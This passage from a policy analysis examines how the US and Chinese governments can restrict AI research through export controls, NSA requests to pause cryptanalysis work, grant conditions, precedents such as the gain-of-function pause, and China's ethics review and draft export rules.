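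Other measures were still proposals at that time. The Protecting American Research and Talent Act, introduced in both chambers in September 2025, would forbid federal funding for fundamental research conducted with many Chinese universities. The DETERRENT Act would require universities to disclose more foreign gifts and contracts. The White House science office had only asked the public for ideas on research security. A proposed amendment to the annual defence act would have made universities track some Pentagon-funded researchers after they left and report any later work for foreign entities of concern, but Congress left it out.

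These proposals would change who may work with whom, but an American group with no foreign partners could still study and publish what it liked. The Commerce Department could go further by narrowing its definition of fundamental research, for example to exclude methods for training very large models. It might be able to do this quickly, because the ordinary requirements for public comment do not apply to rules on military or foreign affairs. Researchers could still challenge the change under the First Amendment, as Bernstein did.

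### The June 2026 order against two Claude models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to two finished models. It directed Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Fable 5 had been on general release for less than a week. The government was worried that users might be able to get around the safeguards limiting its use for finding weaknesses in software, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The firm knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model.

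Anthropic cut off all users, including Americans, because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It objected to the order in a statement that appears in ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so under a statute and through a transparent and fair process. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that set up a voluntary system for vetting advanced models before release.

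The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the models no longer required a licence, even for deemed exports. The restriction had lasted 18 days. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

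The order shows that the executive can take a model away from the public within hours and without a new law. No court decided whether the order was lawful, because the government withdrew it first. The order may have been unusual mainly because it was public. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American code-breaking agency, examines unreleased models more closely than people realise, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

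Such an order could perhaps reach a university that offered a model through its own servers, as Anthropic does. If the model came out of open research and nobody had restricted its publication, the university could argue, as Anthropic probably could not, that the fundamental research exclusion puts the model outside the export rules. The argument would be weaker if the researchers had built the model on a company's confidential weights, because they would have accepted secrecy terms to get them.

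Open weights would be harder to control, because the export rules generally do not cover technology and software that anyone can already obtain freely. In January 2025 the Biden administration followed this principle in a rule that controlled the weights of the largest closed models but not open ones. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. Officials would therefore have to order a university to withhold a model before its release, and they would need to know that the release was coming. They might know about a model that had been trained on a federal supercomputer for two months, but they could easily miss a smaller one that a student can upload in an afternoon.

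Even a successful order might not restrain much research, because it would forbid foreigners access but leave Americans free to continue. Anthropic shut its models down completely only because it could not tell which users were foreign. A university knows the nationality of its students and staff, so it could remove the foreign members of a project and let everyone else continue, though losing them would severely hurt many AI groups.

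### Asking cryptographers to hold back

The government can also ask researchers to hold back voluntarily. It has tried this with cryptography, the mathematics of codes, for almost fifty years. In the late 1970s academics began to publish serious work in a field that the NSA had largely had to itself. In 1978 the government did issue an order, imposing secrecy on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. A 1951 law allows such orders on private inventions, but only once somebody applies for a patent. After protests, officials lifted the order within months.

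The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for an agreement. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened a group of academics and officials. In 1981 the group recommended that authors send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication. The agency could suggest changes or ask an author not to publish, but authors could decline to submit or ignore the advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review was unnecessary and harmful.

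Such requests could easily fail, as one did in 1989. Xerox showed the NSA a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of its researchers, on fast ciphers he had designed. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. But a copy had already reached outside reviewers, and one of them passed it to John Gilmore, an activist and programmer, who posted it on the internet.

In December 2026, news reports revealed a much broader request to AI companies. VandeHei writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. VandeHei was not sure that all of them had, but a Reuters story on Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026),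 cites two people who said that all three had. Anthropic's pause began in October and Google's work nearly stopped in November, both before the request became public.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly reported them to the government (Anthropic, 2026). They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause, and they defended research into such weaknesses, arguing that cryptographers trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it.

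Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, objects to slowing the research at all. She argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger. The companies cite her warning that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. The pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, according to one of Reuters' sources, who noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that is right, a three-month pause could erase the lead.

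Her objection is strongest against a long pause. A short one can be worthwhile if banks and software companies use the time to replace weak encryption. According to the joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027. But a short pause also stops researchers from finding out what else needs replacing.

In 1981 the government left academics free to do any research they liked and asked only to see the finished paper. In 2026 the NSA asked only three companies, but it asked them to stop the research itself. All three had just watched the government take Anthropic's best models off the market, so refusing might have seemed risky. The government took a gentler approach with professors in 1981, and it had far more people to persuade.

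Courts have little chance to review a government request that the recipient accepts. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2024 that officials may try to persuade a private organization not to support someone's speech but may not coerce it. A company that felt coerced would have to sue, and none of the three has. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that the government was right to make decisions in this area.

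Reuters reports that the NSA is considering firmer rules. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, and the agency might see any important finding first. It is not clear whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them. Some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own results if officials classified them. If the law required university researchers to have clearances, it would raise the same First Amendment problems as any other attempt to classify private research.

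There is no report that the NSA has asked universities to pause, but its request to the companies could still affect academics who use their models. A commercial model may soon refuse to help a mathematician look for flaws in a widely used cipher. She could switch to an open-weight model or do the work herself. American law would still let her publish her findings, unless the government could convince a judge that her paper met the 1971 test.

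## Federal research money as a means of restraint

The federal government would need a court order to stop a professor from publishing a paper, but it can reject her next grant proposal on its own. Federal grants pay for much of American academic AI research, so an agency could probably prevent many experiments of a certain kind by refusing to fund them. It could not stop researchers who had other funding, and the Constitution limits the conditions it can attach to its grants.

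### Where an agency can attach a condition

A grant usually begins with a call for proposals, in which an agency such as NSF describes the research it wants. A professor writes a proposal, her university submits it, outside experts review it, and agency officials decide whether to fund it. If they do, the university receives the money, agrees to the terms of the award, and is responsible for any breach. The professor spends the money over several years, mostly on students and staff, and reports on her progress.

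If NSF wanted to stop research on training one model across chips in different places, it could exclude the topic from its calls for proposals. This would be the simplest option legally, but it would not affect existing grants. NSF could also ban the research in the terms of new awards, which would cover a professor who won money for another topic and later switched to the banned one. When a grant came up for renewal, NSF could refuse to renew it or add the ban as a condition. Terminating a grant partway through would work fastest, but it would leave students unpaid and give the university a good reason to sue.

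The Trump administration wants officials to have more discretion in choosing and ending projects. The White House budget office has proposed rewriting the rules for all federal grants, according to the Atlantic Council's *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?* Agencies could end awards that no longer served "agency priorities" or the "national interest", and senior political appointees would see every proposal before a decision. The plan drew more than 55,000 public comments, and NSF has proposed a similar rewrite of its own rules. Trump also plans a board of appointees that would have to unanimously approve grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), according to The Harvard Crimson's *NIH Director Bhattacharya Refuses Trump Demand to Cut Harvard Funding, Politico Reports* (2026).

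An appointee with such powers could block a dangerous AI project within days, but could just as easily block a useful safety project, and might not know enough about AI to tell them apart.

### Choosing research and controlling speech

The federal government may choose what it pays for, but it may not always use its money to control what people say. The Supreme Court set out much of this rule in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), which upheld a regulation that stopped staff at federally funded family planning clinics from discussing abortion with patients. The Court reasoned that the government was only deciding what its own programme would cover, since the organisations that ran the clinics could still discuss abortion in separate programmes.

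Four months later, government lawyers argued that the same reasoning let an agency control what scientists published. Federal judge Harold Greene disagreed in *Board of Tr. of Leland Stanford Un. v. Sullivan* (1991). An NIH institute had planned a five-year study of an artificial heart device at two universities, with about $1.5 million for each. Its contract required researchers to give 45 days' notice before publishing preliminary findings. An official could block publication if the findings might mislead people in ways that threatened public health, or might have "adverse effects" on the agency. If the researchers objected, the official had another 60 days to decide.

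Stanford refused the clause. The institute withdrew the contract and a week later awarded it to St. Louis University, which apparently had no objection.

The government conceded that it could not impose this restraint on scientists it was not paying. Greene held that paying them made no difference here, for two reasons. First, the clause applied to the researchers themselves, whereas the clinic rule applied to a programme. Stanford's scientists could not have discussed their results without permission for five years, even in their own time or with somebody else's money. Second, the Supreme Court had written in *Rust* that universities are a traditional place for free expression, where conditions on funding must not be vague or too broad. Greene asked whether a contracting officer with no scientific training would decide which conclusions were wrong. He ordered the government to give Stanford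 the contract without the clause.

This was one trial judge's decision, so other courts need not follow it. But in 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS must adopt a policy opposing prostitution, partly because the rule governed what they said outside the funded programme.

NSF could therefore probably bar grant holders from spending its money on training runs above 10²² operations, because that only limits what the government is buying. It would have much more trouble defending a term that required grant holders to get its approval before publishing "potentially dangerous" findings. A better clause might name a narrow class of results and give scientists two weeks to decide whether a finding belongs to it. That would answer Greene's objection to vagueness but not his other objection, because a researcher barred from publishing a funded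 result would also be barred from discussing it anywhere else.

Agencies have kept trying to get such clauses. In February 2002 the Pentagon circulated a draft that would have required its approval before researchers published any unclassified work it sponsored. It withdrew the draft after academics and others objected, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2003). Two university associations, COGR and AAU, complained in *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2008) that agencies were increasingly adding limits on publication and on foreign researchers to awards for basic research. Universities have a practical reason to refuse such limits, because accepting them can mean losing the fundamental research exclusion from export controls. But St. Louis University's response suggests that an agency can sometimes find a university that will sign, and an unlawful clause restrains research as well as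 a lawful one if nobody challenges it.

### The pause on gain-of-function experiments

The US government has already used funding to restrain dangerous research, in this case gain-of-function experiments, which alter a virus to learn what would make it more infectious or deadly. In 2012 two groups, in Wisconsin and the Netherlands, published studies of how bird flu could start spreading through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Two years later, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories, the Obama administration stopped new federal funding for some gain-of-function experiments.

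The U.S. Government (2014) announced the pause that October. Agencies would release no new money for projects that they could reasonably expect to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful to mammals or easier for them to catch through the airways. The pause did not cover computer modelling, work on isolated genes, or most tests of viruses found in nature. Agencies stopped the relevant work under existing contracts, but the pause was voluntary for scientists who already had grants, according to a question-and-answer document the government published the next month.

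NIH first wrote to the leaders of 18 projects, asking them to judge whether the pause applied to their work. It eventually paused 21 proposed studies and funded ten of them through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. To grant an exemption, the head of the funding agency had to determine in writing that the research was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Officials had expected to settle on a permanent policy within a year but took more than three.

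The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing proposals that might create more dangerous pandemic viruses. Its eight criteria required reviewers to find, among other things, that the science was sound, that the potential benefits justified the risks, and that no safer method could answer the question equally well. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, called the framework a small step forward but told CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* that the requirement about safer methods left a loophole. If scientists ask whether a particular strain could easily evolve to spread between ferrets, he argued, only the dangerous experiment can answer with certainty, so the proposal will always pass that test. In the same article, Michael Osterholm, a former government adviser, worried that the framework did not specify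 which findings scientists should keep from the public.

AI research would be harder to restrain this way. A virologist who plans to make bird flu more contagious knows what she is trying to produce. Someone testing a new training method usually does not know whether it will cut the computing needed by 5% or by half, so a rule based on what researchers can "reasonably" expect would miss many important advances. NIH could also discuss each experiment with project leaders because only about twenty projects were involved, whereas the NAIRR alone has supported more than 800.

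Researchers could also continue work that fell just outside the definition. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led the Wisconsin study, told CIDRAP that his team had been using a system without live virus to look for mutations that help bird flu viruses multiply in mammals. Once the pause ended, he planned to propose putting those mutations into viruses. An AI group in a similar position could develop a method on small models, then wait for permission to try it on a large one.

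### Private and foreign money

The 2014 pause applied only to federal money. The government encouraged scientists with other funders to join voluntarily but could not make them. Lipsitch wanted a moratorium that covered private money too.

A dispute in 2022 showed how a university could use that gap. Researchers at Boston University combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an early strain of the virus that causes Covid-19, and NIH asked why nobody had told it beforehand. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and that federal grants had only helped to develop the tools and facilities the team used. An AI lab could easily make the same argument. If a federal grant pays a student's salary, a company donates the chips and the university pays for electricity, it is unclear whose conditions apply to the experiment.

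American money can restrain some research abroad. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch bird flu study, had proposals on hold during the pause even though he worked in Rotterdam, outside American jurisdiction. But a foreign lab can look for another funder, and American agencies have no such influence over an institute like BAAI, which relies on Chinese money.

In May 2025 President Trump signed an order that went further than the 2014 pause. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and in others where officials thought oversight was too weak (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research*, 2025). It also told agencies to suspend such research in the United States until they had a new policy. Two days later NIH stopped accepting applications to fund such research (Congressional Research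 Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). On 18 June NIH gave every institution it funds until the end of the month to find and report any such projects (Elliott, 2025).

The order also told officials to develop a strategy to govern, limit and track some research that isn't federally funded, according to Lathrop GPM's *Trump executive order restricts funding for dangerous gain of function research*. Asking for a strategy doesn't give a president general power over private research, so a full ban would probably need Congress. But the order is a stronger deterrent for anyone who also wants federal grants, because agencies may hold a researcher's institution responsible for a breach of the order's terms and may bar violators from federal life-science grants for up to five years.

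NIH has long used a milder version of this approach for recombinant DNA. A university that takes any NIH money for such research must follow the agency's safety guidelines in all its recombinant DNA work, including projects funded by others. A similar condition for AI could require any university with a federal AI grant to report every training run above 10²² operations on its campus. This condition would regulate experiments rather than speech, so it should be easier to defend than the clause Stanford refused. It would also cover most of the country's well-equipped academic groups, though not their students' internships at companies.

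### Harvard's dispute with the Trump administration

Since 2025 the Trump administration has also used research grants to press for changes that have little to do with the research. In April 2025 Harvard rejected demands to change its governance and policies. The administration then froze Harvard's grants, accusing the university of tolerating antisemitism. Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) puts the freeze at more than $2.2 billion, while The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) puts the grants at stake at nearly $2.7 billion.

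In September 2025 Judge Allison Burroughs ordered the government to restore the money. She found that the cuts were illegal retaliation for Harvard's refusal and that the research had little connection to discrimination against Jews, as Casey and Thanawala (2026) report in *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts*. The government appealed, and three judges heard the case on 5 October 2026.

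By then the government had mostly dropped antisemitism as an argument. Its lawyer, Michael Velchik, told the judges that "there's no First Amendment right to money" and that the dispute was about contracts. He relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's August 2025 opinion in a case about NIH grants. On his reading, a university can challenge an agency's policy in an ordinary federal court but must contest the termination of a grant in the Court of Federal Claims. Velchik also pointed to grant terms that allow the government to end the grants "for any policy reason". Harvard's lawyer, Paul Clement, replied that the university was asking for protection against future retaliation, which only an ordinary court can order.

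The judges seemed sceptical of the government. One of them, Sandra Lynch, objected that officials had cut the money without investigating or making findings, although civil rights law sets out a procedure for such cuts.

The argument about courts matters for restraint because the Court of Federal Claims mainly awards money and generally cannot order an agency to resume a project. If Velchik's view prevails, an agency could stop a project it considered dangerous and argue about compensation later. By the time the university won, the students might have left and the research might be out of date.

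Harvard had not reached a settlement as of October 2026. Ashish Jha, a former dean at Brown, said that the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, had tried to arrange one behind the scenes in 2025. In March 2026 the Justice Department filed a separate civil rights suit against Harvard to recover nearly $1 billion in research funding. A judge dismissed the suit in August, and the government appealed. Politico reported that Trump told Bhattacharya in September to cut Harvard's grants again and that Bhattacharya refused.

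Most universities in this position have been less willing to fight. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill became the seventh college to settle with the administration, according to *Tracking the Trump administration's deals with colleges* (Unglesbee, Spitalniak and Schwartz, 2025). Brown, Columbia and the University of Virginia had already settled. Brown, despite having settled, joined 35 other institutions in a brief supporting Harvard's case, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown among universities to back Harvard lawsuit against federal research funding cuts* (2026).

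Harvard is the richest university in the United States, yet it cannot easily replace federal money. In autumn 2026 it set aside $150 million of its own money for research and infrastructure, including computing (Chiasson, 2026, *Garber Announces $150 Million for Harvard Research Amid Federal Funding Uncertainty*). That is about a twentieth of what the government had tried to cut. Harvard was also considering a campaign to raise $500 million for science (Chiasson, 2026, *Harvard Privately Weighs $500 Million Fundraising Push for Scientific Research*). Poorer universities would have far less money of their own to replace federal funding.

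### Whether researchers would trust a safety condition

The disputes show that the government has considerable practical power over universities, at least temporarily. It stopped Harvard's funding immediately, and Harvard needed about five months to get a ruling. But officials used that power against a whole institution over its policies, so the episode is little evidence of how well they could identify and stop one kind of experiment.

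The administration's use of funding threats and conditions probably makes a future safety condition harder to trust. It has also withdrawn grants for research on diversity, environmental justice and gender identity. *Federal Funding Restrictions, Academic Research, and the First Amendment* (2025), an essay in a Georgetown law journal, describes the relevant legal doctrines as conflicting but concludes that most of the administration's threats and conditions are unconstitutional. A professor told that her topic was now too dangerous to fund might reasonably wonder whether officials just disliked it. She would then have less reason to report a worrying result to the agency, and more reason to find a private funder and say nothing.

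A good safety condition should still be defensible in court. Burroughs objected to retaliation and to the weak connection between the research and the alleged offence. Lynch objected to the lack of an investigation. An agency could avoid all three problems if it published its evidence of a specific danger, treated every university alike and restricted only the experiments that created the danger. Its lawyers would have to work harder than before to show that the stated reason was the real one.

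The administration's proposed grant rules would make safety conditions on federal grants even less reliable. If an agency can end a grant whenever its priorities change, it can probably drop a safety condition in the same way. A Chinese official would then have little reason to expect the condition to survive the next election.

### Conditions on work with Chinese partners

Congress and the Pentagon have placed much more elaborate conditions on research with Chinese institutions. In Section 1286 of the 2019 defence act, Congress told the Pentagon to work with universities against foreign interference. Under that section, the Pentagon now publishes a list of foreign institutions and talent programmes that it considers a threat. The list affects who can get grants and what they must disclose, and may damage the reputation of anyone who works with a listed body, according to Mayer Brown.

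Later acts made the consequences more severe. The 2025 act bars Pentagon funding for universities that conduct fundamental research with institutions on the list, according to AAU's *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026). The 2026 act extends the restrictions, which also apply when an individual researcher receives support from a listed body (AAU, *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*). In January 2026 the Pentagon also banned collaborating with businesses on a separate list of Chinese military companies and using their equipment. It announced more spot checks and automated vetting at the same time.

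Bills in Congress would extend this approach to other agencies. The Protecting American Research and Talent Act, for example, would apply the Section 1286 list to all federal funding of fundamental research. Universities have some influence over such bills. They successfully lobbied to keep another, the SAFE Research Act, out of the 2026 defence act, according to *Washington Update*, a newsletter from APLU, an association of public universities.

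The White House called for further limits on 18 August 2026. Its national security science strategy would end federal funding for research involving "high-risk" entities, including the Chinese companies Alibaba and BYD, according to ThePrint's *US' new science strategy tightens China-linked research ties at universities* (2026). The same day, the Pentagon told 30 universities, including Harvard and MIT, to audit their Chinese partnerships and end problematic ones or risk losing federal money. A broader White House science strategy in July treated foreign scientists largely as a liability, on the grounds that they displace American students and may take their skills home.

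Like other research-security measures, these rules mainly control who works together, so former partners can each continue the same experiment alone. The rules could even make mutual restraint harder, because joint projects are one way scientists in each country learn what the other country is doing.

But they have given universities some of the administrative systems that a safety condition would need. Researchers already have to disclose their other sources of support and take security training. NSF has begun reviewing some proposals for national security risks, starting with quantum research. In 2022 Congress also told NSF to plan how to identify research areas that might involve access to classified or otherwise controlled information. NSF could use the same staff and forms to ask about dangerous AI experiments, although reviewers trained to spot foreign ties would need different expertise.

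### How much research a condition would reach

US universities spent nearly $109 billion on research in the 2023 fiscal year, according to NSF's annual survey, and the federal government paid for about 55% of it. The federal share has been higher in computer science, at roughly two-thirds. There seems to be no official figure for AI alone, but its federal share may be somewhat lower than computer science's, perhaps 60%, because companies are unusually interested in AI.

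The reach of a condition would depend on its wording as well as on that share. If grants last four years on average and agencies replace a quarter of them each year, a condition would cover approximately these shares of academic AI research, measured by spending:

| The condition applies to | After one year | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| New federal grants | 15% | 60% |
| New and existing federal grants | 60% | 60% |
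| All AI research at universities with federal AI grants | Nearly all | Nearly all |

These figures assume that every agency adopts the condition. If only NSF did, the condition would cover less research, because the Pentagon also funds a great deal of academic computer science. The figures also include all the research the condition would cover, which is more than it would stop, because some groups would move a forbidden project to private money. The condition would reach less research if Congress cut federal grants.

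Renting the chips for such a project need not cost much. The run of 10²³ operations that 100 H100s could complete in 30 days takes 72,000 chip-hours. At $2 to $3 an hour, a common price in 2025, that costs $144,000 to $216,000. A foundation or a company could easily pay that, and so could many universities.

Over time, people cost more than that training run. A doctoral student can easily cost a grant $100,000 a year, including tuition and overheads, so a group of six would spend as much on students every four months as on the run. Federal money therefore has more influence over which topics students spend years on than over whether one determined group can carry out one experiment. If agencies stopped funding a topic, fewer students would join it and fewer would become professors who could train others. That could keep a young field small for a long time, but it would be slow to affect a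 field that companies were already hiring for.

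## How the Chinese state can direct or stop research

Chinese officials can refuse to fund research at a university or an institute, and they can give orders to the people who run it. They can also use broader laws than American officials can. The Science and Technology Progress Law, as revised in 2021, forbids research that endangers national security, harms the public interest or violates scientific ethics. The state secrets law lets officials classify scientific findings. China's constitution guarantees the freedom to do research, but Chinese courts cannot strike down a statute for violating that freedom, so a professor has no equivalent of Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit over his encryption program.

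The state's legal power is therefore in little doubt. It is less clear whether an order would reach everyone doing a particular kind of research, or whether China's leaders want to give one.

### From the central leadership to a laboratory

Suppose China's leaders decided to stop research on training one model across many scattered groups of chips. The decision would probably come from a Party body such as the Central Science and Technology Commission. The Party created the commission in 2023 to oversee science policy, and the science ministry serves as its office. Other bodies could also claim a role, since the Cyberspace Administration regulates online services, the industry ministry oversees much of the AI industry, and the commerce ministry controls technology exports. One or more of them would issue the decision as a notice.

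The education ministry would send the notice to the universities it runs, and provincial governments would pass it to most of the others. Each university's Party committee would instruct its schools and departments, and a dean would tell the professor. She could lose her post, her laboratory or her chance of promotion if she refused.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences already sends routine instructions to its institutes through Party channels. In spring 2026 its Party-building office sent the institutes' Party committees and discipline inspectors a notice about proper conduct over the May Day holiday. One institute reprinted the notice for staff in a clean-government bulletin, which also included cases of officials who had wasted public money and the full text of China's new rules on AI ethics.

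At a new-type institution, the order would probably go through the city that founded it. A ministry would inform the Party leaders of Beijing or Shanghai, a city department would speak to the institute's board or director, and the director would tell the research teams. The city could back the order by threatening to cut the institute's next budget. Part-time staff, including many of BAAI's scholars, would be less certain to receive the order, and they could continue the work in their university groups unless their universities had received it too.

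### Who appoints the leaders

| Institution | Who chooses its head | Formal role of the Party committee |
|---|---|---|
| About thirty leading universities, including Peking and Tsinghua | The Party's central leadership | Leads the university and decides major matters |
| Most provincial universities | The provincial Party leadership | The same |
| New-type institution | Its board, which includes the founders and funders | Varies with the legal form, and is often unclear |

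The Higher Education Law puts the president of a public university under the leadership of its Party committee. The committee decides the university's internal structure and who runs its departments. It doesn't normally choose the topics of individual experiments, and most of its members would struggle to judge them.

A private non-profit such as BAAI is formally different. Under the Party's constitution, Party organisations in these non-profits are meant to publicise and carry out Party policy, while others handle ordinary management. This may not matter much in a conflict, because a director who is a Party member must obey higher Party bodies wherever he works, and a director who isn't a member still depends on the city for money.

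There is little evidence about particular institutes. Public accounts leave unclear how much Shanghai's Party leaders, rather than the board, were responsible for choosing Zhou Bowen as director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. There is also no well-documented case of a Party committee at BAAI or the Shanghai laboratory overruling a director about research. The Party could probably do so under the formal rules, but the rules don't indicate how often it tries.

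Control over appointments also gives only limited control over daily work. *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021), a study of a state-led association of companies, universities and government bodies, notes that the central government controls who leads the large, strategic state-owned companies, yet state-owned companies do not necessarily follow every order from above. Control is probably even weaker at a university, where the president is unlikely to know what a doctoral student is running on four chips.

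### Rules for public services

China's best-known AI rules hardly apply to research. The Interim Measures for generative AI, which the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued in July 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The final text exempts universities, research institutes and companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. The April 2023 draft had no such exemption.

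Other rules follow a similar pattern, according to *Panoramic Analysis of China's AI Regulations* (2026), a guide by the law firm Han Kun. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms apply to anyone who uses such algorithms to send information to people online. The rules on synthetic text, images and voices, which took effect in January 2023, also cover suppliers of the technology, so a lab whose model powered a popular app might have to register the model.

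A university group can therefore train a model, test it and write a paper without going through any of this. The position is less clear if the group publishes the weights, because the public can then download and use the model even though the group isn't running a service. The 2023 measures do not settle whether publishing weights counts as providing a service to the public. In practice, whoever builds a public service from the weights seems to be the one who has to comply.

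### How ethics review works

Ethics review takes place much earlier in the research process. The science ministry and nine other bodies issued general rules in 2023 that took effect that December. They cover research on people and animals, as well as other research that might endanger health, the environment or public order. An institution whose work in AI, medicine or the life sciences involves sensitive questions must set up an ethics committee of at least seven people, including some from outside the institution.

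In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies followed with rules specific to AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. The rules apply to universities, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. The stated purpose of the earlier draft was to prevent AI from endangering lives or undermining the social order that the Party leads (CSET's translation, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*). An institution can set up its own committee or pay an outside service centre to do the ethics review. Reviewers should consider human well-being, fairness, and whether the system is controllable and trustworthy, including details such as how researchers select training data (Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026)).

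Suppose a team at BAAI wants to develop a system that decides by itself which hospital patients need urgent treatment. The team applies to the institute's committee with a plan and an account of the risks. The committee can approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. Under the 2023 rules it normally has 30 days to decide, and two-thirds of the members present must agree.

This project would also need a second review by outside experts, because it is on a short list of riskier activities. China Electronics News, a trade newspaper, gives the three kinds of AI research on the list:

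- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can mobilise the public or guide social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health

After its own committee's initial review, the institute would apply for the second review. Centrally owned companies and bodies directly under central Party and government departments apply to the relevant ministry, and everyone else applies to the local authorities. BAAI would presumably apply to Beijing's city authorities, and Peking University to the education ministry, which runs it. The authorities appoint a panel, which has 30 days to check whether the first review was lawful and reasonable. The institute's committee then makes the final decision in light of the panel's opinion. It must normally check on an approved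 project at least every six months, and a major change in the risks means starting the review again. The general rules of 2023 let a committee suspend or end a project it has already approved.

The 2023 rules give China a regular procedure for asking about danger before an experiment begins, which the NAIRR lacks. They also require institutions to enter their committees and listed projects in a national register, which would help officials find work they wanted to stop.

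But the three categories concern what a system would be used for and how it might affect society. None mentions training compute, general capabilities, or the risk that a model might escape human control. A broad reading of the second category could cover almost any powerful chatbot, but a method that halves the cost of training would probably fall outside all three, as would research on training across chips in different locations.

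The procedure also relies on researchers to apply for review and on their colleagues to judge the applications. A committee whose members work for the institute may be reluctant to reject its director's favourite project. A project that already has regulatory approval in the relevant field can also be exempt from the second review, according to CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026). The system is new, and in May 2026 the industry ministry launched a trial in provinces with national pilot zones for AI to work out how to put the review into practice (Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026)). It is too early to say how many projects, if any, the committees will reject.

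### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Twenty-three of these concern AI. The proposal would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26.

The proposed bans on AI exports would cover methods for automatically generating and altering malicious code. They would also cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and agents built for defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Exports of technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities would be restricted. Models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or with certain world-leading capabilities,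 could also be restricted, according to Chan's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026).

The parameter threshold would affect companies more than institutes. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but Shanghai AI Laboratory's Atria Dawn Preview and Nex-AGI's Nex-N2.5 are built on company models below the threshold. Beijing could still restrict such releases because of their capabilities. GLM-5.2, the base of Atria Dawn Preview, is almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities, according to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026).

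The controls are very lenient on open release. China's commerce ministry (2026) explained in a question-and-answer statement that a developer who wanted to publish a restricted technology as open source would need a licence, but officials would issue it automatically, almost as soon as they received the application. The same would apply to joint research that uses foreign resources. The controls would not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers.

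The American fundamental research exclusion protects researchers before their paper appears, but the Chinese draft excludes only technology that is already public. It is less clear what a scientist must do before publishing a restricted method for the first time. The ministry's statement describes no procedure for checking new papers, so the ministry probably does not plan to review them all, but the draft's wording would let officials object to one.

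The Chinese draft is narrower in another respect. The commerce ministry's test is whether restricted technology leaves China. A professor in Shanghai who explained a method to a foreign student there would not obviously be exporting anything, whereas in the United States the same conversation could be a deemed export. People abroad could also keep using a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface, but installing it on servers overseas would normally need a licence.

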